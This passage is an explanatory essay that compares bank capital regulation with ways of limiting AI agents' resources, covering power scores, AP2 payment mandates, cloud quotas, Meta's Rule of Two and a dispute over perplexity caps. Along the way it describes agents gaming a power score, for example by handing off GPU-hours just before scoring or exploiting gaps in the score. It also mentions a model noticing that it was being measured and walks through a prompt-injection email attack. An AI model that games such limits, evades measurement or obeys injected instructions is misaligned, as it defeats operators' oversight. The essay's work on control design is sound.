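With the right weights, the bank could hold either €100 billion of loans, earning €1.5 billion, or €200 billion of securities, earning €1 billion, so it would choose loans. The regulator's mistake lets it hold €400 billion of securities, which earn €2 billion, so it moves entirely into the asset whose risk the regulator has underestimated. The correct weights would require it to have €20 billion of capital, twice what it has.

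If the regulator adds a leverage limit of 4%, total assets can't exceed €250 billion. The best mix under both limits is then €50 billion of loans and €200 billion of securities.

| Rules in force | Loans (€bn) | Securities (€bn) | Earnings (€bn) | Capital it should have (€bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct weights | 100 | 0 | 1.5 | 10 |
| Wrong weight | 0 | 400 | 2.0 | 20 |
| Leverage limit alone | 250 | 0 | 3.75 | 25 |
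| Wrong weight and leverage limit | 50 | 200 | 1.75 | 15 |

Adding the leverage limit cuts the shortfall from €10 billion to €5 billion, and the regulator doesn't need to know which weight was wrong. On its own, however, the leverage limit gives the worst result of the four. It requires the same capital for every asset, so the bank concentrates on the riskiest one. The two limits work better together because each restricts choices that the other allows.

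In *The Dog and the Frisbee* (2012), Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England went further, arguing that regulators facing an uncertain world should rely on simple rules, as a dog does when it catches a frisbee without solving equations. By their estimate, the capital calculation for one large bank could involve several million parameters. Many of these are estimated from short runs of data, so a complicated formula may fit past losses closely but predict new ones badly. In a sample of about 100 large banks, they found that the simple leverage ratio before the crisis distinguished later failures from survivors better than the risk-weighted ratio did.

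That result comes from a time when many of these banks, especially in Europe, had no leverage limit to meet. They had a strong reason to make their risk-weighted ratio look good and much less reason to manage their leverage ratio. Once regulators enforce the leverage ratio, banks start managing it too, and it may predict less well. The studies of the leverage ratio that Behn and colleagues cite do find that it encourages banks to cut their repos at the end of the year.

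### When different limits bind different banks

In *Strengthening and Streamlining Bank Capital Regulation*, Greenwood, Hanson, Stein and Sunderam (2017) argue against imposing many limits at once. They object that different limits bind different banks, so the same activity needs different amounts of capital depending on which bank does it.

Suppose two banks are subject to the 10% and 4% rules above. Bank X has mostly loans, and the risk-weighted requirement limits it. Bank Y has mostly very safe assets, so it has more capital than it needs under that requirement, but it is at the leverage limit.

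| New business | Capital Bank X needs | Capital Bank Y needs |
|---|---|---|
| €100 loan, weight 100% | €10.00 | €4.00 |
| €100 of securities, weight 25% | €2.50 | €4.00 |

Loans will tend to go to Y and securities to X. If capital costs 10% a year more than borrowing, the loan costs X 60 cents a year more than it costs Y. Y will get the loan even if X could assess and manage it for 50 cents less than Y could. Loans will keep going to Y until it has so many that the risk-weighted requirement binds Y too. The leverage limit was supposed to catch hidden risks, but here it pushes risky lending towards the bank with less experience of it.

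Greenwood and colleagues therefore want regulators to merge their capital requirements into one wherever possible. They know that banks game fixed rules, and they see stress tests as a more flexible way to respond. In a stress test, regulators ask how a bank would cope with a severe recession.

This argument is more persuasive when the weights are accurate, because a second limit then adds distortions and catches nothing. But if even one weight is wrong, a single requirement can pull a whole industry into the same asset, as it did the invented bank, and that does much more damage than some loans going to the wrong lender. Regulators have decades of records on loan losses for setting risk weights, and they still get some wrong. An operator who weights contacts against GPU-hours has almost no evidence to use, so the argument for a backstop is stronger for AI agents than for banks.

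### An agent that can see its score

If an operator scores its agents only at midnight, Agent B could hand its 4,000 GPU-hours to another agent at 11 p.m. and take them back at 1 a.m. The operator can log what agents hold all day without waiting for a report, so it should score the most each agent held at any time, much as the Seveso rules count the largest amount of a chemical likely to be on site. A daily average would understate what an agent can do. An agent that has payroll access for one hour a day has, on average, access to about 4% of a system, yet one hour is plenty of time to redirect the salaries. Daily averages work for banks because a bank rarely picks the day it fails, whereas an agent can choose to act during the hour it has access.

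Like the invented bank, an agent with a power penalty would favor whatever the score underweights, such as GPU-hours scored below their market price. If a contact and a GPU-hour each add one point to the score and the contact is twice as useful for the agent's task, the agent will collect contacts. A separate cap on contacts would then restrain the agent as the leverage limit restrains the bank.

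Putting several caps on each agent could cause the kind of distortion that Greenwood and colleagues describe. Suppose Agent A has reached its cap on money and Agent B its cap on computing. A lead agent dividing work between them will send purchases to B and heavy calculations to A, regardless of which agent is better at each task. This is probably a smaller problem for agents than for banks, because the operator owns both agents and can move an allowance between them in a few minutes, while a change to the Basel rules takes years.

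The size of the banks' response is a poor guide to how strongly an agent would respond. Banks have to keep customers and satisfy auditors, supervisors get most of their reports quarterly, and the score is one of many things bank managers care about. Banks still cut their scores by about 7% at year-end. When designers put a power score into an agent's training objective, training repeatedly searches for behaviour that lowers the score, and the agent can earn reward by exploiting any gap between the score and its real power. That could produce a far larger response than the banks'. An agent trained without the score isn't under this pressure, and may not respond at all unless a lower score would help with its task.

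Secrecy might help in that second case. The Basel Committee publishes its cut-offs and world totals so that banks can see how their actions affect their scores, but an operator doesn't need to do the same. During training, however, a secret formula gives little protection, because the agent learns which actions are penalized. A deployed agent may also work out that someone is measuring it, as Claude Fable 5.2 did in the vending machine test.

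Banks supply the data for their own scores, and national authorities then check them. Operators have a clear advantage over these supervisors because they can read an agent's bank balance, computing quota and permissions directly from the systems that grant them, so the agent can't misreport them. Contacts are harder to verify, as is anything the agent has acquired elsewhere, such as an email account it opened for itself or computing time someone else pays for.

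## Separate limits and combination rules for deployed AI agents

Payment systems and cloud platforms already limit what AI agents can do without using a power score. Each limit has its own pass-or-fail test.

### Spending mandates and cloud quotas

In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for purchases by AI agents. Eco's *AP2 Protocol Explained* lists Mastercard, PayPal and American Express among more than 60 launch partners. A user who won't be present for a purchase first approves a mandate, a signed digital document with conditions that the payment must meet. The agent then picks the goods and signs the payment. The company that supplies the payment credentials, such as card details, checks the payment against the mandate before releasing them.

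A sample in AP2's *Payment Mandate* allows up to $200, names one merchant and expires after an hour. Thirteen seconds later, the agent signs a payment of $199 to that merchant. A mandate can include several kinds of limit:

| Limit | What a payment must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Amount range | The amount is between a minimum and a maximum |
| Allowed payees | The merchant is on the list |
| Execution date | The date falls within a set period |
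| Recurrence | Enough time has passed since the last payment, and the agent has payments left |
| Budget | This payment and all earlier ones together stay within a total |

A payment has to pass every test in the mandate. Spending only $50 of a $200 limit doesn't allow the agent to use a second merchant or take an extra hour, and a payment of $201 fails however much time is left. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires ordinary, predictable code to run these checks, because it treats an agent built on a language model as a potential attacker. It also recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish its task.

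Within a single resource, an agent can use less now and keep the rest for later. Suppose a mandate allows one payment a month for a year, up to $200 each and $1,000 in total. An agent that spends $200 a month runs out after five payments, but one that spends $80 a month can make all twelve. This tradeoff needs no weights because both limits are in dollars.

Separate limits still need consistent units. AP2 defines the maximum amount in whole cents, yet one of its examples has a maximum of 100.50, which looks like dollars. If one program writes 20000 to mean $200 and another reads it as dollars, the agent can spend $20,000. A programmer can find and fix this mistake without deciding how money compares with compute, access or contacts.

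Cloud providers limit computing with quotas and access with permissions. A quota might let a company run eight GPUs at once in one region. A permission allows a particular action on a particular resource, such as reading the files in one folder. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may get an agent into a system without determining what it is allowed to do there. Quotas and permissions apply separately, so an agent can't use spare GPU quota to open another folder or get more GPUs because it has few permissions.

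A quota of this kind limits how many GPUs run at once, not the total work they do. Eight GPUs running for 30 days use 5,760 GPU-hours, more than the invented computing threshold of 5,000 in the chemical-style score. An operator who wants to cap the total also has to limit time or spending.

### Comparing the shapes of the rules

Separate limits and a weighted sum can both start from the same fractions, in which each f is the amount of one resource divided by its limit. Separate limits require

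largest of (f₁, f₂, f₃, f₄) ≤ 1,

while the rule for hazardous substances corresponds to

f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + f₄ ≤ 1.

With the earlier thresholds of $50,000, 5,000 GPU-hours, 4 systems and 2,500 contacts, Agents A and B both have a largest fraction of 0.8. Separate limits therefore don't distinguish between them, even though A is near only its money limit and B is near three limits.

With the same thresholds, the sum rule is always stricter than separate limits. No fraction can be negative, so none can be larger than the total, and any bundle that passes the sum rule also passes the separate limits. The reverse isn't true, since both agents pass the separate limits but have totals above 1.

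An operator who finds this too strict could raise the ceiling on the sum to 4, which would let an agent fill all four limits at once. It would also let an agent that holds only one resource have four times that resource's limit, for example $200,000 or 10,000 contacts. A ceiling between 1 and 4 is stricter than separate limits for some combinations of resources and looser for others.

| Bundle | Total | Separate limits | Sum up to 1 | Sum up to 2 | Sum up to 4 |
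|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1.19 | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Agent B | 2.45 | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| All four limits full | 4 | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| $100,000 and nothing else | 2 | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| $200,000 and nothing else | 4 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The separate limits become stricter than the sum rule if the operator leaves the sum rule unchanged but cuts each limit to a quarter ($12,500, 1,250 GPU-hours, 1 system and 625 contacts). Each of the four resources then adds at most 0.25 to the sum, so every bundle within the lower limits also passes the sum rule. But an agent with $40,000 and nothing else scores 0.8 and passes the sum rule, even though it has more than three times the money that the separate limit allows.

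The safer rule therefore depends on where the operator sets the thresholds. If each original threshold corresponds to $100,000 of possible losses and losses add up, an agent within the original separate limits could cause up to $400,000 of losses. Under the sum rule or the quartered limits, it could cause at most $100,000. An operator could easily set the looser limits by accident. For example, the finance team might choose the largest budget it could tolerate and the IT team the largest computing quota, each as if the agent had no other resources.

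The sum rule and the quartered limits allow the same maximum loss, but they suit different kinds of work. If one agent buys supplies and another trains models, the sum rule lets the first hold nearly $50,000 and the second nearly 5,000 GPU-hours, while the quartered limits would restrict both more tightly. If every agent needs a little of everything, the quartered limits hardly restrict them and are easier to check. They also prevent agents from trading one resource for another. Under the sum rule, an agent that gives up $10,000 can have 500 more contacts.

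An operator could also use a rule that is stricter than separate limits but looser than the plain sum, such as squaring the fractions before adding them and requiring the result to be at most 1. Under this rule, A gets 0.71 and passes, while B gets 1.85 and fails. But someone would have to justify squaring the fractions rather than, say, cubing them, which is about as hard as justifying a weight.

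### When harm depends on money times access

Separate limits work badly for complements, because each test covers only one resource. Suppose an agent can commit its whole budget once in each payment system it can use, before staff reconcile the accounts at night. The possible loss is then

loss = money × number of systems.

The table leaves out computing and contacts, and keeps the limits of $50,000 and 4 systems.

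| Money | Systems | Possible loss | Separate limits | Sum of two fractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 (Agent A) | 1 | $40,000 | Pass | 1.05, fail |
| $5,000 (Agent B) | 3 | $15,000 | Pass | 0.85, pass |
| $25,000 | 2 | $50,000 | Pass | 1.00, pass |
| $50,000 | 4 | $200,000 | Pass | 2.00, fail |

If the operator can tolerate a loss of $100,000, the separate limits are too loose. Halving either one would fix that. But a money limit of $25,000 would stop Agent A, and a limit of 2 systems would stop Agent B, although neither agent could cause even half the tolerable loss. Separate limits can keep a product below any level, but only by forbidding many bundles whose possible losses the operator could tolerate.

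The sum rule does better here but still makes mistakes. The largest loss it allows is $50,000, when each resource is at half its limit. However, it rejects Agent A and accepts the bundle in the third row, which could do more damage. A direct limit on the product, money × systems ≤ $100,000, sorts all four bundles correctly. But it would also let an agent with no systems hold any amount of money, so the operator would still want a cap on money because it can be lost in other ways.

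The gap between the two rules widens as more resources multiply each other's effects. If harm were proportional to the product of all four fractions, an agent that reached every separate limit could do 256 times as much harm as the most harmful agent allowed under the sum rule, which would have a quarter of each limit.

### Conversion, many agents and missing limits

Separate limits can also fail when an agent can turn one resource into another. Agent A has only 500 GPU-hours, but at $2 an hour its $40,000 would buy 20,000 more, four times the limit. The operator's cloud quota would stop this if A bought the hours through the operator's account, but not if A used a different provider. A lower cap on money would reduce the problem, but a list of allowed payees like the one in AP2 addresses it more directly by restricting what the agent can buy.

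Spending also frees up room under a cap on what an agent holds. If the operator tops up an agent's account to $50,000 every week, it never holds more than the limit but can spend $2.6 million in a year. AP2's budget avoids this by counting all earlier payments. A limit on contacts could likewise count everyone the agent has written to this year, not just the people now in its address book.

Caps on individual agents don't limit what a group of them can hold. Ten agents that each stay within a $50,000 limit can together hold $500,000. Dakota, a payments company, describes a smaller version of this problem in its documentation. Each payee in a spending rule can have its own budget, so three payees at $1,000 each let an agent spend $3,000, and adding a fourth raises that to $4,000 without anyone approving a larger amount. Dakota therefore accepts a new payee only if the rule also has an overall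 ceiling on the amount or the number of payments. Replacing a payee counts as adding one, because the new payee's budget is still unspent.

An operator can do the same for a group of agents, with one limit on their combined money and another on their combined computing, without setting tradeoff rates. Cloud quotas often work this way, since they usually apply to a whole account or project, and its agents share them. Contacts need more care because they can overlap. If ten agents can each write to the same 2,500 customers, together they reach 2,500 people, not 25,000, although each customer could get ten messages. The current version of AP2 doesn't cover delegation from one shopping agent to another, so a lead agent and its sub-agents have no standard way to share a payment mandate.

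The last problem is that an agent might have a resource that nobody thought to limit, such as a good reputation with suppliers, a long memory of customers' habits or the ability to start new agents. A weighted sum that leaves out such a resource has the same weakness.

A list of permissions is safer than a list of caps when something is left out. Cloud permissions usually start from nothing, so an agent can do only what it has been granted, whereas anything missing from a list of caps has no limit. A payment mandate can contain both. A list of payees rules out every other merchant, but a mandate with only a maximum amount doesn't itself restrict whom the agent can pay. Adding a new kind of limit takes some work, because AP2 requires each to have its own type, data format and evaluation method.

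Starting from nothing is harder with contacts, because an operator can restrict an agent to approved email addresses but can't list everything the people at those addresses might do for it.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Lower caps don't help when one unit of each resource is enough to do harm, as with access to one payroll system and one contact who approves payments. A combination rule forbids holding the two together, whatever the amounts. Businesses have long applied such rules to people, such as barring the person who enters an invoice from approving it.

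Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a combination rule for AI agents. Without supervision, an agent may have at most two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs, such as emails from strangers
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it can change things or communicate with the outside world

The rule is a defence against prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions contained in text it reads as if they came from its user. Meta calls this a fundamental, unsolved weakness of language models, and intends the rule to apply until models can reliably detect and refuse such instructions. Meta based the rule partly on a similar policy for the Chromium browser and partly on the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta".

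Meta explains the reasoning with the example of an email assistant. A spam message contains an instruction to collect the user's private emails and forward them to the attacker. For the attack to work, the assistant has to read the spam (A), have access to the inbox (B) and be able to send messages (C). Removing any one of these prevents the attack. The assistant could read only emails from trusted senders, work without private data, or send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

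An agent that needs all three properties can still run if a person approves its actions or another reliable check covers them. In one of Meta's examples, a travel assistant searches the web, knows the user's private details, and makes bookings and payments, each of which the user has to confirm. An agent's properties can also change during a session. It might browse the internet without access to anything private, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

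The rule avoids the problem of choosing weights. With 1 for each property an agent has and 0 for each it lacks, it amounts to

A + B + C ≤ 2.

This rule forbids only one of the eight possible combinations, the one with all three, so identifying it requires no tradeoff rate. The rule can be written as a sum with equal weights, but the weights make no difference. Weights of 5, 3 and 2 with a ceiling of 8 would give the same rule, since every pair adds up to 8 or less and all three add up to 10.

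Operators must still decide what counts as sensitive or untrustworthy. A shared calendar and a payroll system might both give an agent property B, although the payroll system is far more dangerous. The rule has no middle level for a calendar, so a cautious operator would supervise harmless agents and a relaxed one would fail to supervise some dangerous ones.

Evoke Security (2025) objects to the reliance on human approval, arguing that it shifts the burden to the user, which the company says is known to fail, and that other configurations limit what the agent can do. It calls the rule a good start but not enough, and recommends that developers work through the threats to each agent's workflow. Meta itself mentions users who confirm warnings without reading them, and admits that approval suits some jobs badly, such as background processes. The objection is strongest for agents that ask often,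 because a person who has approved 200 harmless bookings may not read the next one closely.

Two properties can also be enough to do harm. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a diagram of the rule that labels every overlap of two properties "Safe". But an agent with properties A and C and no private data could follow a stranger's instruction to send spam. Unlike the diagram, Meta's text includes the caveat that the rule is not sufficient against spam, an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges.

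That last exception matters a great deal when the goal is to limit an agent's power. Meta's example of an agent with B and C writes and runs code on a company's internal systems, including live ones, with as few human checks as possible. The rule allows this because filters keep untrustworthy data away from the agent. That makes sense as protection against an outsider taking control of it. But if the concern is that the agent itself might make a bad decision or seek power, this is the most dangerous of Meta's examples, and the Rule of Two doesn't restrict it.

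Combination rules also have to cover groups of agents. Suppose one agent reads strangers' emails and has access to private files, while another can only send messages. Each agent follows the rule on its own, but if the first can tell the second what to send, the pair has all three properties. The operator could apply the rule to the pair or have a person check what they send each other.

An operator also can't write a rule for every combination. Fifty permissions form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. Meta's rule is manageable because it sorts permissions into two broad properties, B and C, and adds a third about inputs. It works for attacks that follow a known chain, but a dangerous combination nobody has thought of would get through, just as it would with separate limits.

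### The dispute over one number for capability

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic argued over whether one number could help set limits on AI models. The dispute concerns what a model can do, not the resources an agent holds. The same model could run an agent with $40,000 or one with nothing.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity as a way to compare developers' models and inform shared safety standards. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower figure is better. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to the n pieces of text that actually came next,

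perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/pₙ)^(1/n).

A model that gives each correct piece of text a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Pachocki argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of text, so progress in prediction explains much of the progress in AI.

Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, notes that the post refers to perplexity as a standard for measuring progress, and dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

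Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which included Anthropic's own figures. Kaplan called the measure an excellent research tool but wrote that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. These include that it covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to write code or solve scientific problems. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports two of Anthropic's objections. A limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, much as banks move into assets with low risk weights, and companies could use the time to find better ways to train models.

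Reinforcement learning can make a large difference to a model's capability score. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining results but scored 127 and 149, and Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart.

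Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated that among models that anyone can download, capability scores at a given perplexity rose 52% as fast as those of the best models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies' models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

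Perplexity is also measured per piece of text, and different models split text into different pieces. Suppose one model splits a word into two pieces and gives each a probability of one half, for a perplexity of 2. Another treats the word as a single piece and gives it a probability of one quarter, for a perplexity of 4, even though both models gave the whole word the same probability. Measuring per letter would fix this, but the result would still depend on which text the testers chose.

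*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) shows how a company could game a limit on perplexity. A model that never writes the letter Z gives zero probability to any text that contains one, so its perplexity on such text is infinite, however capable it is. Auditors would notice that, but a subtler version might pass. If a model with a perplexity of 4 gave one piece of text in every hundred a probability of one in a billion, its perplexity would rise to about 4.9, and it would look weaker while keeping nearly all of its abilities.

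Larsen and colleagues still support a limit on perplexity as one of several limits. They think it would slow progress, and that companies and auditors could improve the standard as they found ways to game it. They would also restrict improvements in training methods, since a company could save these up and catch up quickly once the limit was relaxed. OpenAI's proposal is closer to this than it might seem from the argument over one number, because Pachocki wrote of common limits based on "perplexity and other measurements".
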